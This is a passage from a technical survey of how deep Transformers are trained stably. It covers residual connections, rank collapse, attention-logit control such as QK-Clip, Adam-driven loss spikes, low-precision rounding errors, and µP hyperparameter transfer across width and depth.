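The smaller Olmo 3 has 32 blocks with two layers each, so a signal passes through 64 layers. If each layer replaced its input with an output 0.9 or 1.1 times as large, these factors would compound, and the chain rule would multiply the gradient by the same factors on its way back. The table compares such plain stacks with a residual stack, in which each layer normalises its input and adds a vector of length one in an unrelated direction. The signal starts at length one.

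| Layers passed | Plain, factor 0.9 | Plain, factor 1.1 | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 2.14 | 3.00 |
| 32 | 0.034 | 21 | 5.74 |
| 64 | 0.0012 | 446 | 8.06 |

In the residual stack, squared lengths add up, so the length after l layers is only √(1 + l). Residual connections also help the gradient, because the derivative of x + F(x) is 1 + F′(x), and the 1 gives the gradient a direct path through every layer.

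A change to the residual connection can bring the compounding back. Hyper-connections replace the single residual path with several parallel ones and mix them with a learned matrix at each layer, so the direct path becomes a product of matrices. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) reproduces measurements from a model with 27 billion weights in which this product made signals unstable, as measured by its largest row sum for the signal and its largest column sum for the gradient. *mHC* (2025) addresses this by allowing only matrices with non-negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to one. Products of such matrices have the same property, so both measures stay at one at any depth. DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-weight model uses this design with four paths (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Kimi's 2.8-trillion-weight K3 model also changes how information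 flows across depth, using a component called Attention Residuals.

### Rank collapse

Attention outputs are weighted averages, and repeated averaging makes tokens more alike. For example, if two tokens are a and −a, their scores are the products of the tokens, and their values are the tokens themselves, then one attention layer without a residual connection turns a into a·tanh(a²), which is close to a³ when a is small. Starting from 0.8, successive layers give 0.45, 0.091, 0.00075 and 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. As the tokens become more similar, their scores do too, so the next layer averages them more evenly.

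Yihe Dong and colleagues proved in *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) that pure attention behaves this way in general. The token representations approach a rank-one matrix with identical rows, doubly exponentially with depth. Residual connections and feed-forward layers counteract this collapse. In the example, a residual connection turns 0.8 into 1.25 after one layer, so the tokens move apart.

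Rank collapse also stops attention from learning, for the same reason that attention could not learn in Han and Ghoshdastidar's model while all the output weights were equal. If all the values are the same, changing the attention weights has no effect on the output, so the query and key matrices receive no gradient. Lorenzo Noci and colleagues proved a version of this in *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022), assuming that attention is uniform at initialisation. They also found that the gradients of queries and values can differ greatly in size, which may be one reason why Transformers need Adam. As a remedy, they multiply each layer's contribution by 1/√L in a model with L layers, which would reduce the final length in the residual stack above from 8.06 to 1.41.

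Long contexts cause a similar problem within a single layer, which Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024) call rank collapse in width. At initialisation, attention is spread over many tokens, and an average of 4,096 unrelated vectors is 1/64 as long as each of them. The averaged output is therefore mostly the component that all the tokens share. *Mind the Gap*, their paper, proposes removing this component from the attention matrix.

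These results explain why a deep Transformer needs residual connections, but they describe the start of training and do not determine how well the model learns once its weights have changed.

### Normalisation before or after the sum

The original Transformer normalised after adding the residual, computing Norm(x + F(x)). Most later language models compute x + F(Norm(x)) instead. Ruibin Xiong and colleagues compared the two arrangements in 2020. Their bound on the gradient for the last feed-forward layer does not shrink with depth when normalisation comes after the sum, but falls as 1/√L when it comes before. It falls because the final normalisation before the output divides the signal and its gradients by the signal's length, which reaches 8.06 in the residual stack.

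Normalising after the sum also weakens the direct path. If x and F(x) are unrelated and equally long, their sum is √2 times as long, so normalisation shrinks the contribution of x to 71%. After 64 layers, the direct path has about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its original strength, so gradients have to travel through the layers themselves.

Xiong and colleagues concluded that large early gradients make warmup necessary when normalisation comes after the residual sum. When they put normalisation before the sum, they got comparable results without warmup. Kosson and colleagues later found that warmup also helps GPT-2, which normalises before the sum, so these large gradients cannot be the whole explanation of warmup.

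The drawback of normalising first is that deep layers contribute little. In the residual stack, the first layer adds a vector as long as its input, but the 64th adds one only an eighth as long as its input. Wenfang Sun and colleagues reported in 2025 that removing deep layers from several well-known language models often did little harm. According to their analysis, the variance of the signal can grow exponentially with depth in such models, leaving the deepest blocks with almost no effect.

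Their remedy multiplies the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l, and it lowered the loss of the models they trained. The residual stack does not reproduce this benefit, since the scaling reduces its last layer's relative contribution from 12.5% to about 5%. The improvement must therefore depend on how the signal grows during training, which a stack of random layers cannot show.

### Training without normalisation

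In 2025, Jiachen Zhu and colleagues replaced every normalisation layer in several Transformers with

γ·tanh(αx) + β,

applied to each entry separately, where α, β and γ are learned. They chose this function because the inputs and outputs of normalisation layers in trained models often follow a similar S-shaped curve. Language models with 7 to 70 billion weights, trained on 200 billion tokens, reached almost the same loss as with RMSNorm.

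This result rules out some accounts of why normalisation is necessary. RMSNorm gives the same output if its input doubles, so the scale of the preceding weights hardly matters. The replacement lacks this property. With α = 0.5, γ = 1 and β = 0, it turns an input of 1 into 0.46 and an input of 2 into 0.76. Unlike RMSNorm, it also computes no averages over the vector. A theory that attributes stable training to either feature has to explain why Transformers can train without it.

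Both functions limit extreme values. The replacement turns an input of 10 into 0.9999, so a growing residual signal cannot make the next layer's input arbitrarily large. But similar results do not prove that the two functions work for the same reason. The replacement also requires a starting value for α, and in language models the best value depended on the model's width and differed between attention and other layers.

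### When attention logits grow

Normalising a layer's input does not limit the query and key matrices, so attention logits can still grow. The table shows how the softmax changes when the scores 1, 0 and −1 are multiplied by the same factor. Entropy measures how evenly attention is spread and is at most 1.10 for three tokens. The last column is the rate at which the largest attention weight changes with its own score.

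| Factor | Largest weight | Entropy | Sensitivity to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.041 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.00000004 | 0.000000002 |

At a factor of 20, the gradient can hardly correct a head that attends to the wrong token. Large logits make attention insensitive to changes in the scores in most places, but very sensitive near a tie. If two scores both equal 1,000, raising one of them by 0.1% shifts its weight from 0.50 to 0.73.

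Shuangfei Zhai and colleagues named this state entropy collapse in 2023, after finding that it accompanied unstable training in several kinds of Transformer. They proved a lower bound on attention entropy that falls exponentially as the largest singular value of the logit matrix grows. Their method divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value and multiplies the result by a learned number. They used it to train a vision Transformer without warmup, weight decay, layer normalisation or an adaptive optimiser.

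Engineers had mostly seen such failures in very large models, where experiments take a lot of compute. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues showed in 2023 that small models fail in the same ways at high learning rates. They reproduced both the growth of attention logits and a drift of the output logits, the scores for each possible next token. The remedies used in large models also worked in the small ones, so researchers could study these instabilities with much less compute.

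### Normalising queries and keys

The usual remedy for growing attention logits is to apply RMSNorm to each query and key. In a head with dimension d, both vectors then have length √d, so a logit cannot exceed √d, or 11.3 for d = 128. This limit no longer holds if learned factors rescale the vectors after RMSNorm. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) removed these factors from its model for tables because they kept growing and eventually raised the gradient norm.

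Training stability can also depend on which numbers are normalised together. Olmo 3 normalises the queries of all heads in a layer together, and does the same for the keys. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) reports that when this scheme was used with Muon, a few heads came to dominate and their logits kept growing. This can happen because the scheme fixes only the length of all the heads' vectors combined, not the length of each one. If one of 32 heads takes up the whole length in both the queries and the keys, its logits can be 32 times as large as the maximum possible when each head is normalised separately. Switching to separate normalisation suppressed the growth.

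Normalising both queries and keys may be unnecessary. *QUEST* (2026) reports stable logits without normalising the queries, in experiments where standard attention crashed after about 20,000 steps. *QuacK*, a method from *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025), normalises neither. A change in the query alters the logit by an amount proportional to the key's size, so the method lowers the query learning rate when the key weights are large, and vice versa. It matched the stability of query-key normalisation and trained about 10% faster, but the runs lasted only 5,000 steps.

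### Kimi K2's logit clipping

Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, called experts. It has 1.04 trillion weights but uses 32 billion for each token. Its developers trained it with Muon, which produced larger logits than AdamW in their experiments. In a test model with 53 billion weights, the largest logits quickly passed 1,000.

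They could not simply normalise the keys. K2 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed version of the keys and never reconstructs the full keys when generating text. Capping the logits after the dot product was not enough either, because the queries and keys could still grow. *Kimi K2* (2025) therefore introduces QK-Clip, which acts on the weights:

1. During each step, record the largest logit S for every head.
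2. After the optimiser's update, compute γ = 100/S for any head in which S exceeds 100.
3. Multiply that head's query and key matrices by √γ each.

If a head reaches a logit of 400, γ is 0.25 and the method halves both matrices, which reduces the logit to 100. All heads share the part of the key that encodes position, so the method leaves that part unchanged and applies the full factor γ to the matching part of the query.

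The team trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike (a sudden jump in training loss). The largest logit stayed at the limit of 100 for about 30% of the run and then declined on its own. In the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of heads needed clipping at least once, and none needed it afterwards. A stricter limit of 30 had almost no effect on the loss of a 3-billion-weight model, so clipping does not seem to harm learning. But the team did no full-size run without clipping, so we can't tell from K2's smooth loss curve how many spikes the method prevented.

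The K2 team's explanation for Muon's larger logits is still a hypothesis. Muon's updates have nearly equal singular values, whereas a few directions dominate Adam's updates. The team suggests that this makes Muon's updates more likely to align with the weights' existing large singular directions and enlarge them. Logits depend on the product of the query and key matrices, so growth in both matrices has a multiplied effect.

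*QK-Normed MLA* (2026) showed how to normalise queries and keys in latent attention without storing the full keys. In models with 400 million weights, this kept logits lower than QK-Clip did and produced fewer large gradient spikes. DeepSeek-V4's attention design also allows queries and keys to be normalised directly, so its developers did not use QK-Clip.

The developers still encountered loss spikes, which they traced to extreme values in the expert layers. Returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. Two other measures worked. One computes the router's choices with slightly older weights, and the other limits values inside the experts to a fixed range, such as −10 to 10. They write that a full theoretical understanding of both "remains an open question".

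### Loss spikes and Adam

Loss spikes were a familiar problem before anyone could explain them. *COPUS* (2026) reports that Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM had roughly 20 during training. The team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batches that followed. The same batches caused no spike when the team replayed them from other checkpoints, so the data alone could not be responsible. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an open model unrelated to Kimi K2, reports that most spikes came in the first 40% of training. The model's developers intervened only when a spike was wide, because training recovers from narrow ones without help.

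*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces many loss spikes to v, Adam's running average of squared gradients. The paper demonstrates the effect on the loss ½x², whose curvature is always 1. As x approaches zero, its gradient shrinks, v decays and Adam's effective step size η/√v grows. At β₁ = 0.9, Adam becomes unstable when this step size exceeds 38, the same threshold as in the edge-of-stability experiments. The gradient then starts to grow, but v keeps falling and the effective step size keeps growing until the squared gradient exceeds v.

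In one run with β₂ = 0.99, Adam crossed the threshold at step 782, but v did not start to rise until step 845. During those 63 steps, √v fell by about 27%, which left the effective step size about 37% above the threshold. With a smaller β₂, v reacts faster. If the gradient reaches twice √v, a single step raises v by 15% at β₂ = 0.95 but by only 0.3% at β₂ = 0.999.

Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in a Transformer with about 10 million weights. All seven of its spikes occurred when the rescaled curvature along the gradient stayed above the stability limit for several steps. Lowering β₂ from 0.999 made spikes less frequent in a 187-million-weight language model trained on 100 billion tokens. *COPUS* describes a related case in which engineers increase the batch size and learning rate during a run. Steps are then briefly too long because v still reflects the old gradients.

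The proof covers only the one-dimensional quadratic, and in large models the shape of the loss probably contributes too. The advice to lower β₂ also conflicts with Marek and colleagues' finding that very small batches need a β₂ close to 1. The two may be compatible, because strong gradient noise keeps squared gradients large and so prevents v from decaying.

### Rounding errors in the output layer

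Some failures late in training arise from computer arithmetic. Most large runs use BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps about two to three significant decimal digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers.

Low-precision rounding matters for the output logits because Adam can make all of them drift in the same direction. With exact arithmetic, the drift would be harmless, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. Suppose there are only two tokens, with logits 1.6 and 0.8, so the first has a probability of 69%. After a drift of 300, the logits are 301.6 and 300.8, which BF16 rounds to 302 and 300, raising the first token's probability to 88%.

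The gradients of the output layer sum to zero across the vocabulary, so SGD leaves the average logit vector unchanged. Adam divides each entry by a different number, so its updates generally don't sum to zero and the average drifts. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, found that this drift can make a run fail after it has appeared stable for most of its length. They trained 28-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens at a high learning rate and varied only the precision of the output layer. Models that stored this layer in BF16 failed earlier than those that used BF16 only for its computations. With 32-bit arithmetic, all five runs remained stable.

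PaLM's remedy, z-loss, penalises large output logits. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues found that it keeps the rounding error small, as does subtracting the average output vector after every step. Training the output layer with SGD also works, which is surprising because this layer accounted for most of Adam's advantage over SGD on text in the June 2026 study. Here, SGD had a momentum of 0.99 and a separately tuned learning rate, and the final loss was competitive with AdamW's. The experiments used unusually high learning rates to provoke failures, so the results may not carry over fully to large runs.

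### Rounding errors in attention

FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention with little memory, has caused similar failures. For more than two years, users reported that a small GPT-2 model trained with it in BF16 could suddenly diverge after several thousand steps. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, traced the failure to the second layer, where rounding the attention output caused an error in the gradient. When several tokens tied for the highest score and their values were negative, the rounding errors tended to have the same sign. The affected gradients also pointed in similar directions across steps, so the errors accumulated in the weights. A small change to the softmax that avoided the biased rounding kept training stable for 600,000 steps.

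This did not fix every case. In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 450-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens with FlashAttention-3. The gradient norm began to grow after 25 billion tokens and rose a thousandfold, and the final loss was 0.2 higher than with 32-bit attention. Qiu and Yao's released code stalled early on this model.

The remaining error comes from another sum that should be zero, the sum of the attention-score gradients for each query. When it is zero, a component that all the keys share has no effect on the query's gradient. Suppose the score gradients are 1.003, −1 and −0.003. BF16 rounds the first to 1, which leaves a sum of −0.003. If the first entry of every key is 65,536, the first entry of the query's gradient is about −24 after scaling, instead of zero.

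After Chen, Dong and colleagues repaired the known rounding problem, the median error in the query gradients was still 219% of the gradients' true size. Their further correction restores the zero sum and reduces the error to 0.34%. It makes each step 4.7% slower, and the model reaches the same loss as with 32-bit attention.

The experiment also shows that large attention logits, usually described as a cause of instability, can be a result of faulty gradients too. With accurate gradients, typical logits in the two affected layers were below 10 after 33.6 billion tokens. With the rounding error in the gradients, they reached 40,000 to 50,000. Rounding alone would not explain why the K2 team saw logits grow faster with Muon than with AdamW, so there is probably more than one cause.

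### Which came first, the remedy or the explanation

For most of these practices, engineers found the remedy years before researchers explained it.

| Practice | In use by | Later explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Residual connections in Transformers | 2017 | Tokens become alike without them, 2021 |
| β₂ = 0.95 in language models | 2020 | v responds sooner to rising gradients, 2025 |
| Normalised queries and keys | 2020 | Large logits reduce attention entropy, 2023 |
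| Penalty on output logits | 2022 | Adam causes drift, 2025; rounding makes it harmful, 2026 |
| Avoiding FlashAttention in BF16 | 2023 | Rounding errors accumulate, 2025 |

Theory has made a few successful predictions. Xiong and colleagues' analysis of gradients implied that models with normalisation before the sum could train without warmup, and this held in their experiments. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues published Adam's stability threshold in 2022, three years before Bai and colleagues found spikes starting there. Wortsman and colleagues correctly predicted that a larger model would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, but they did this by extrapolating the growth of attention logits in smaller models and had no theory of why the logits grew at that rate.

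None of this work predicts when the loss will spike in a large run. The curvature along the gradient gives some warning, but engineers would have to measure it during the run, and Bai and colleagues note that this takes a lot of compute for models with far more than 200 million weights.

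## Carrying hyperparameters from small models to large ones

Engineers can try dozens of learning rates on a small model, but they can usually afford to train a very large one only once, so they would like to tune the small model and copy its settings. Maximal update parametrisation (µP), which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021, gives rules for adjusting those settings for width, the length n of the vectors inside the model. It is the clearest case of theory changing how people train Transformers. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) says that many language models with published recipes use some version of µP, and that configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest it did too.

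### Deriving the learning rate from the width

µP starts from the demand that one training step should change each layer's output by an amount that does not depend on n. Take a hidden matrix W with n inputs, each of size about one, and outputs yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ. The initial weights are random and unrelated to x, so the terms of the sum partly cancel and its size grows only as √n. Initial weights with variance 1/n therefore keep the output at about one.

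The terms of an update do not cancel. On a single example, the gradient for Wᵢⱼ is δᵢxⱼ, where δᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to yᵢ. Adam's first step is almost exactly sign descent, so it changes Wᵢⱼ by −η sign(δᵢ) sign(xⱼ), and the output for that example changes by

Δyᵢ = −η sign(δᵢ) Σⱼ |xⱼ|.

Every term now has the same sign and the sum grows in proportion to n, so η has to shrink as 1/n. If the inputs are standard normal, |xⱼ| averages about 0.8, so a learning rate of 0.01 changes the output by about 2 at width 256 and about 33 at width 4,096. At the larger width, µP reduces the rate to 0.01 × 256/4,096 = 0.000625, which brings the change back to about 2.

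Other parts of the model need different rules. The embedding layer looks up one vector per token without summing, so a step of η changes its output by η at any width.

| Part | Adam learning rate | Rate at width 4,096 if it is 0.01 at width 256 | Initial variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | Constant | 0.01 | Constant |
| Hidden matrices | 1/n | 0.000625 | 1/n |
| Output layer | 1/n | 0.000625 | 1/n² |

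µP also divides attention logits by the head dimension d instead of √d. Queries and keys come from the same inputs and become correlated during training, so their dot product grows as d.

No single learning rate works for every layer of a wide model. A rate high enough for the embeddings makes the attention and output logits blow up, while a rate low enough for the hidden matrices leaves the embeddings almost untrained.

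### The 2022 test on GPT-3

In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) extended µP from SGD to Adam and tested it on a model too large to tune directly. They searched for hyperparameters on a model with width 256 and 40 million weights, then used the best ones to train a version of GPT-3 with width 4,096 and 6.7 billion weights. The search used 7% as much compute as the large run. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and performed about as well on benchmarks as the 13-billion-weight GPT-3.

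The comparison had two flaws. The new model often diverged in 16-bit arithmetic, so the team trained it in 32-bit while the baseline stayed at 16-bit. The baseline also mistakenly used a different method of encoding token positions. A smaller experiment on German–English translation was better controlled. For the same total compute, the team could test 64 settings on a 4-million-weight model or five on the 40-million-weight target. The median translation score was 35.33 with transfer and 35.00 with direct tuning. Training diverged when the team copied settings without µP.

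Later work suggests that most of µP's benefit comes from one rule, which keeps the embedding learning rate constant as width grows. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli started from a set-up in which every layer's learning rate falls as 1/n. It differs from µP in the learning rates of the embeddings and normalisation layers, the initial output weights and the attention scale. They trained all 16 combinations of these four choices at widths from 128 to 2,048. Keeping the embedding rate constant was enough to match µP. Surprisingly, embeddings that learned too slowly also made training unstable. Changing only the attention scale, in either the starting set-up or µP, made wide models more sensitive to errors in the learning rate.

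### Two ways to scale depth

µP as derived above covers only width. To extend it to a model with L layers, theorists generalise the factor of 1/√L that Noci and colleagues put on each layer's contribution:

h ← h + L^(−α) F(h).

In a network whose L layers each contribute L^(−α) · F, the contributions are unrelated at initialisation, so their sum scales as √L · L^(−α). As L grows, this sum stays constant in size if α = ½ and vanishes if α = 1. Training changes the contributions in a coordinated way, so the total change is L · L^(−α) times the change in one layer's F. To keep the total change constant as L grows, the change in each F has to scale as L^(α−1).

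| Effect in a 64-layer model | α = ½ | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined size of the initial random contributions | 1 | 0.125 |
| Change in each layer's F, relative to a one-layer model | 0.125 | 1 |

At α = ½, the random differences between layers survive, but each layer learns less in deeper models. At α = 1, every layer learns fully, but the layers together contribute almost nothing at initialisation. Both limits are well defined, so mathematics alone does not settle the choice. *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan, 2024) describes training at infinite depth, for any α from ½ to 1, with a differential equation whose random term survives at initialisation only when α = ½.

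In 2023 Greg Yang and colleagues favoured α = ½, on a heuristic argument about the diversity of features, and held that no value of α gives true transfer across depth. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Don't be lazy*. They point out that at α = ½ each layer of a very deep model barely changes during training, so it acts almost as a linear function of its weights and its nonlinearity is wasted. Their scheme, CompleteP, sets α = 1 and adds matching rules for normalisation layers, weight decay and Adam's ε. In Transformers with 2 to 128 layers, the best learning rate remained stable across depths under CompleteP but shifted under µP and at α = ½. For models with about 1.9 billion weights, CompleteP needed 11.8% less compute than µP to reach the same loss at the best shape, and 34.4% less in a thin model with 179 layers.

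The evidence favours α = 1 for language models trained with AdamW, though Dey and colleagues compared only the two end values of α. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) also found that hyperparameters transfer across depth at α = 1, and corrected CompleteP's rule for ε in the embedding layer.

*Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) derives a different rule, in which the learning rate falls with depth L as L^(−3/2). On small vision Transformers trained for three epochs, this rule cut the typical error in the predicted rate from a factor of 2.1 to 1.14. CompleteP keeps the learning rate of the hidden matrices constant with depth but shrinks each layer's contribution, so we can't tell from the exponents alone which rule is better. How the best rate changes with depth also depends on the optimiser.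 *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026) tested GPT-2 at seven depths. Muon's best learning rate hardly changed, while AdamW's fell slightly and deep models became unstable at the rate that suited shallow ones.

### Why the best learning rate settles early

A well-defined limit at infinite width suggests that the best learning rate converges as width grows, but not that it has nearly converged by width 256. Yang and colleagues called this a theoretical puzzle. For the transfer to be useful, the small model has to be wide enough that its best learning rate matches the large model's, but its loss still has to be clearly worse. Otherwise there would be no reason to train the large model.

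Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, gave the first proof that the best learning rate converges as width grows in networks with many layers. The networks are linear, with L trained matrices between fixed input and output layers, and are trained by full-batch gradient descent on squared error. For a single example with target y and inputs whose mean square is k, an infinitely wide network predicts ηLky after one step with learning rate η. The best learning rate is therefore 1/(Lk), or ⅓ for three matrices and k = 1. At width n, the best rate differs from this limit by order 1/√n. If the output weights start with variance 1/n instead of μP's 1/n², the best rate shrinks to zero as the network widens. Hayou also proves convergence for later steps, provided the limiting loss has a single best rate, but does not show how fast it happens.

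The practical value of transfer depends on how this speed compares with the speed at which the loss improves as width grows. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) suppose that the loss approaches its infinite-width value as n^(−p) and the best learning rate approaches its limit as n^(−q). Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error in the learning rate, so a rate copied from width n raises the loss by about n^(−2q). They call transfer fast if 2q exceeds p, and prove that this is exactly when tuning a small model beats tuning the large one for the same compute.

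Suppose p = q = ½ and the compute needed for a run grows as n². With a million times more compute, direct tuning of one setting reduces the excess loss by a factor of about 22, and transfer reduces it by a factor of about 32. With three settings to tune, the factor for transfer is still about 32, but the factor for direct tuning falls to about 12 because the search uses more of its compute on a growing grid.

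µP does not guarantee fast transfer. Ghosh and colleagues trained a two-layer network to decide whether a point lies outside a ball, and the best rate under µP converged so slowly that transfer had no advantage. In another two-layer network it shifted abruptly at width 8,192. So the explanation has to involve the task and the optimiser as well as the scaling rules.

They propose that a few directions in each weight matrix determine the best learning rate. In a four-layer language model trained with Adam, they split the decrease in loss between the 60 most effective directions of each matrix and the rest. The first part accounted for most of the decrease and was almost the same at every width. The rest improved with width but depended little on the learning rate, so the best rate at width 128 was still almost optimal at 2,048. With Muon, the decrease was spread over more directions, and the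 copied rate was noticeably worse on wide models. This evidence is qualitative, and the split comes from completed runs, so engineers can't yet use it to predict whether transfer will work.

Run length is another difficulty, because µP's derivation fixes the number of training steps while the width goes to infinity. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) lets both grow. It proves that, for a linear network with one trained matrix, transfer stays fast if the number of steps grows more slowly than √n, where n is the width. At a width of 4,096, √n is 64, and language models train for many thousands of steps, so the theorem does not guarantee fast transfer in real runs. The paper does not show that transfer fails beyond that limit.

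### Weight decay and the width rule

Kosson and colleagues argue that µP's rule for hidden matrices works for a different reason from the one in its derivation. They measure changes relative to current sizes:

relative change in output = alignment ratio × relative change in weights.

The alignment ratio measures how strongly a layer's update lines up with its inputs, relative to how strongly its weights do. µP assumes that updates line up fully and weights only by chance, so the ratio should grow as √n. Kosson and colleagues found that this held only briefly in Llama-type language models, and that the ratio soon fell to about one at every width.

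Large batches are one cause. After a gradient step on B examples at width n, an example's own gradient changes its output by an amount proportional to n, while the other examples' gradients change it by about √(Bn) if those are unrelated. These experiments used roughly one million tokens per batch and a width of 2,048, which makes the contribution from other examples about 23 times larger. These random contributions then outweigh the coordinated sum behind the 1/n rule. At first, the batch behaves more like a single example because its gradients agree, as seen in the warmup experiments.

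Once the ratio is one at every width, wide and narrow layers need the same relative change in their weights, and weight decay can provide it. Suppose successive AdamW updates are unrelated and each moves a weight by about η. The mean squared weight r² grows by η² per step and shrinks by 2ηλr², so it settles at η/(2λ). The relative update is then

η/r = √(2ηλ).

| Case | η | λ | Relative update |
|---|---|---|---|
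| Width 256 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 4.5% |
| Width 4,096, same λ | 0.000625 | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| Width 4,096, λ multiplied by 16 | 0.000625 | 1.6 | 4.5% |

The last row, known as independent weight decay, cancels µP's reduction in the long run. But it transferred well when Kosson and colleagues trained models with up to a billion weights on 20 billion tokens. Keeping λ fixed, which follows µP's logic throughout training, transferred poorly.

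µP's lower learning rate matters only at the start of training, before the weights reach their settled size. At 16 times the width, the relative update begins at a sixteenth of what it would be without µP and gradually catches up, which acts as an extra warmup. When Kosson and colleagues replaced µP's scaling with an exponential warmup, transfer was again good, though slightly less stable at high learning rates. Extending the usual linear warmup to half of the run did not work.

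This account is compatible with the importance of the embedding rate. Kalra and Barkeshli kept the 1/n rule for hidden matrices in every variant, while Kosson and colleagues questioned that rule and left the embedding rate constant. The two groups disagree about how necessary weight decay is. Kalra and Barkeshli's most stable variants transferred well without it, and adding it did not fix the unstable ones. Kosson and colleagues also saw partial transfer without decay. They attribute this to weights growing until they are proportional to the learning rate, after which the relative update no longer depends on that rate.

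### The averaging timescale

AdamW's weights are a decaying sum of past updates. Each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, so an update made k steps ago keeps a fraction (1 − ηλ)ᵏ of its size. This fraction falls to 37% after about

1/(ηλ) steps.

The timescale 1/(ηλ) is about 33,000 steps for η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1. SmolLM3's peak learning rate of 0.0002 gives 50,000 steps, or 118 billion tokens, which is about 1% of its run. Almost nothing of its initial weights or early updates remains directly in the final model, but they still affect it indirectly because they determined where later gradients were computed. Kosson and colleagues raise this indirect effect as an objection to treating the final weights as a plain average over the data.

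Xi Wang and Laurence Aitchison proposed keeping the timescale constant across model sizes, as independent weight decay does. This is reasonable if every model sees the same data, but developers often train larger models on more data, for example 20 tokens per weight. The number of weights grows as n², so with a fixed batch size the number of steps does too. ηλ must then fall as 1/n² for the timescale to remain the same fraction of the run. According to Kalra and Barkeshli, an analysis by Shane Bergsma and colleagues (2025) implies this rule.

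The two rules move weight decay in opposite directions as the width grows. When the width grows 16-fold, µP divides η by 16. λ then rises from 0.1 to 1.6 if the amount of data stays the same, but falls to 0.00625 if the data grows in proportion to the number of weights. Kalra and Barkeshli tried the 1/n² rule and found that the best learning rate drifted less, but the loss's sensitivity to the learning rate varied with width. They leave the correct scaling as an open question.

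### The critical batch size

The noisy version of the descent lemma shows where the benefit of larger batches runs out. Let s² be the noise variance for one example, so that a batch of B has variance s²/B. With the best learning rate for each batch size, the guaranteed drop in loss per step is

(‖∇f‖²/2L) · 1/(1 + B_c/B), where B_c = s²/‖∇f‖².

The critical batch size, B_c, is the ratio of noise to signal. If B_c stays constant during a run, training with batch size B takes a number of steps proportional to 1 + B_c/B and a number of examples proportional to 1 + B/B_c.

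| Batch size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 B_c | 11 | 1.1 |
| B_c | 2 | 2 |
| 10 B_c | 1.1 | 11 |

Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed a trade-off of this form in 2018. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that this trade-off gives no single best batch size. A developer who cared only about cost would use a batch of one, and one who cared only about time would use the whole dataset. The formula predicts that B_c rises during training as the gradient shrinks.

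The formula leaves out the optimiser, although the 2025 measurements by Srećković and colleagues show that Adam benefits from much larger batches than SGD. Critical batch sizes also differed between the datasets that Cai and colleagues compared in 2026. SmolLM3's similar results with batches of 2 and 4 million tokens suggest that neither was far above the critical size for AdamW on that model. Developers therefore still have to measure the critical batch size or extrapolate it from smaller runs.

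### Training length, experts and context length

For several other ways of enlarging a run, engineers rely on fitted rules or on what has worked in experiments. In 2022 Yang and colleagues found, in tests on small Transformers, that settings also carried over to longer training and longer text sequences, but they had a theoretical justification only for width.

Training length has received the most attention since then. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that copied learning rates work mainly early in training and that weight decay has to change for them to keep working later. The common alternative, a fitted power law like DeepSeek's, needs its own search, which takes a lot of compute, and may fail outside the range searched. Even Dey and colleagues, who derived their rules for width and depth, took their batch sizes from a power law in compute.

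In mixture-of-experts models, the router and the number and size of the experts can also grow. *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) derives rules for both the router and the experts, and under these rules the learning rate transfers across width with a slight upward drift. A simpler scheme applies the ordinary µP rules to each expert but not to the router. It has no such derivation, but the learning rate transferred under it too.

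Rules for scaling a model in separate directions, such as width and depth, may also fail when combined. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) studies Scion, an optimiser related to Muon, and reports preliminary evidence that its learning rate transfers when width and depth grow together. The supporting theory treats width and depth separately, under different assumptions about the architecture, so the evidence for joint transfer comes from experiments with three model sizes, the largest with 24 layers and a width of 1,536.

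## Muon and the case for matrix-based updates

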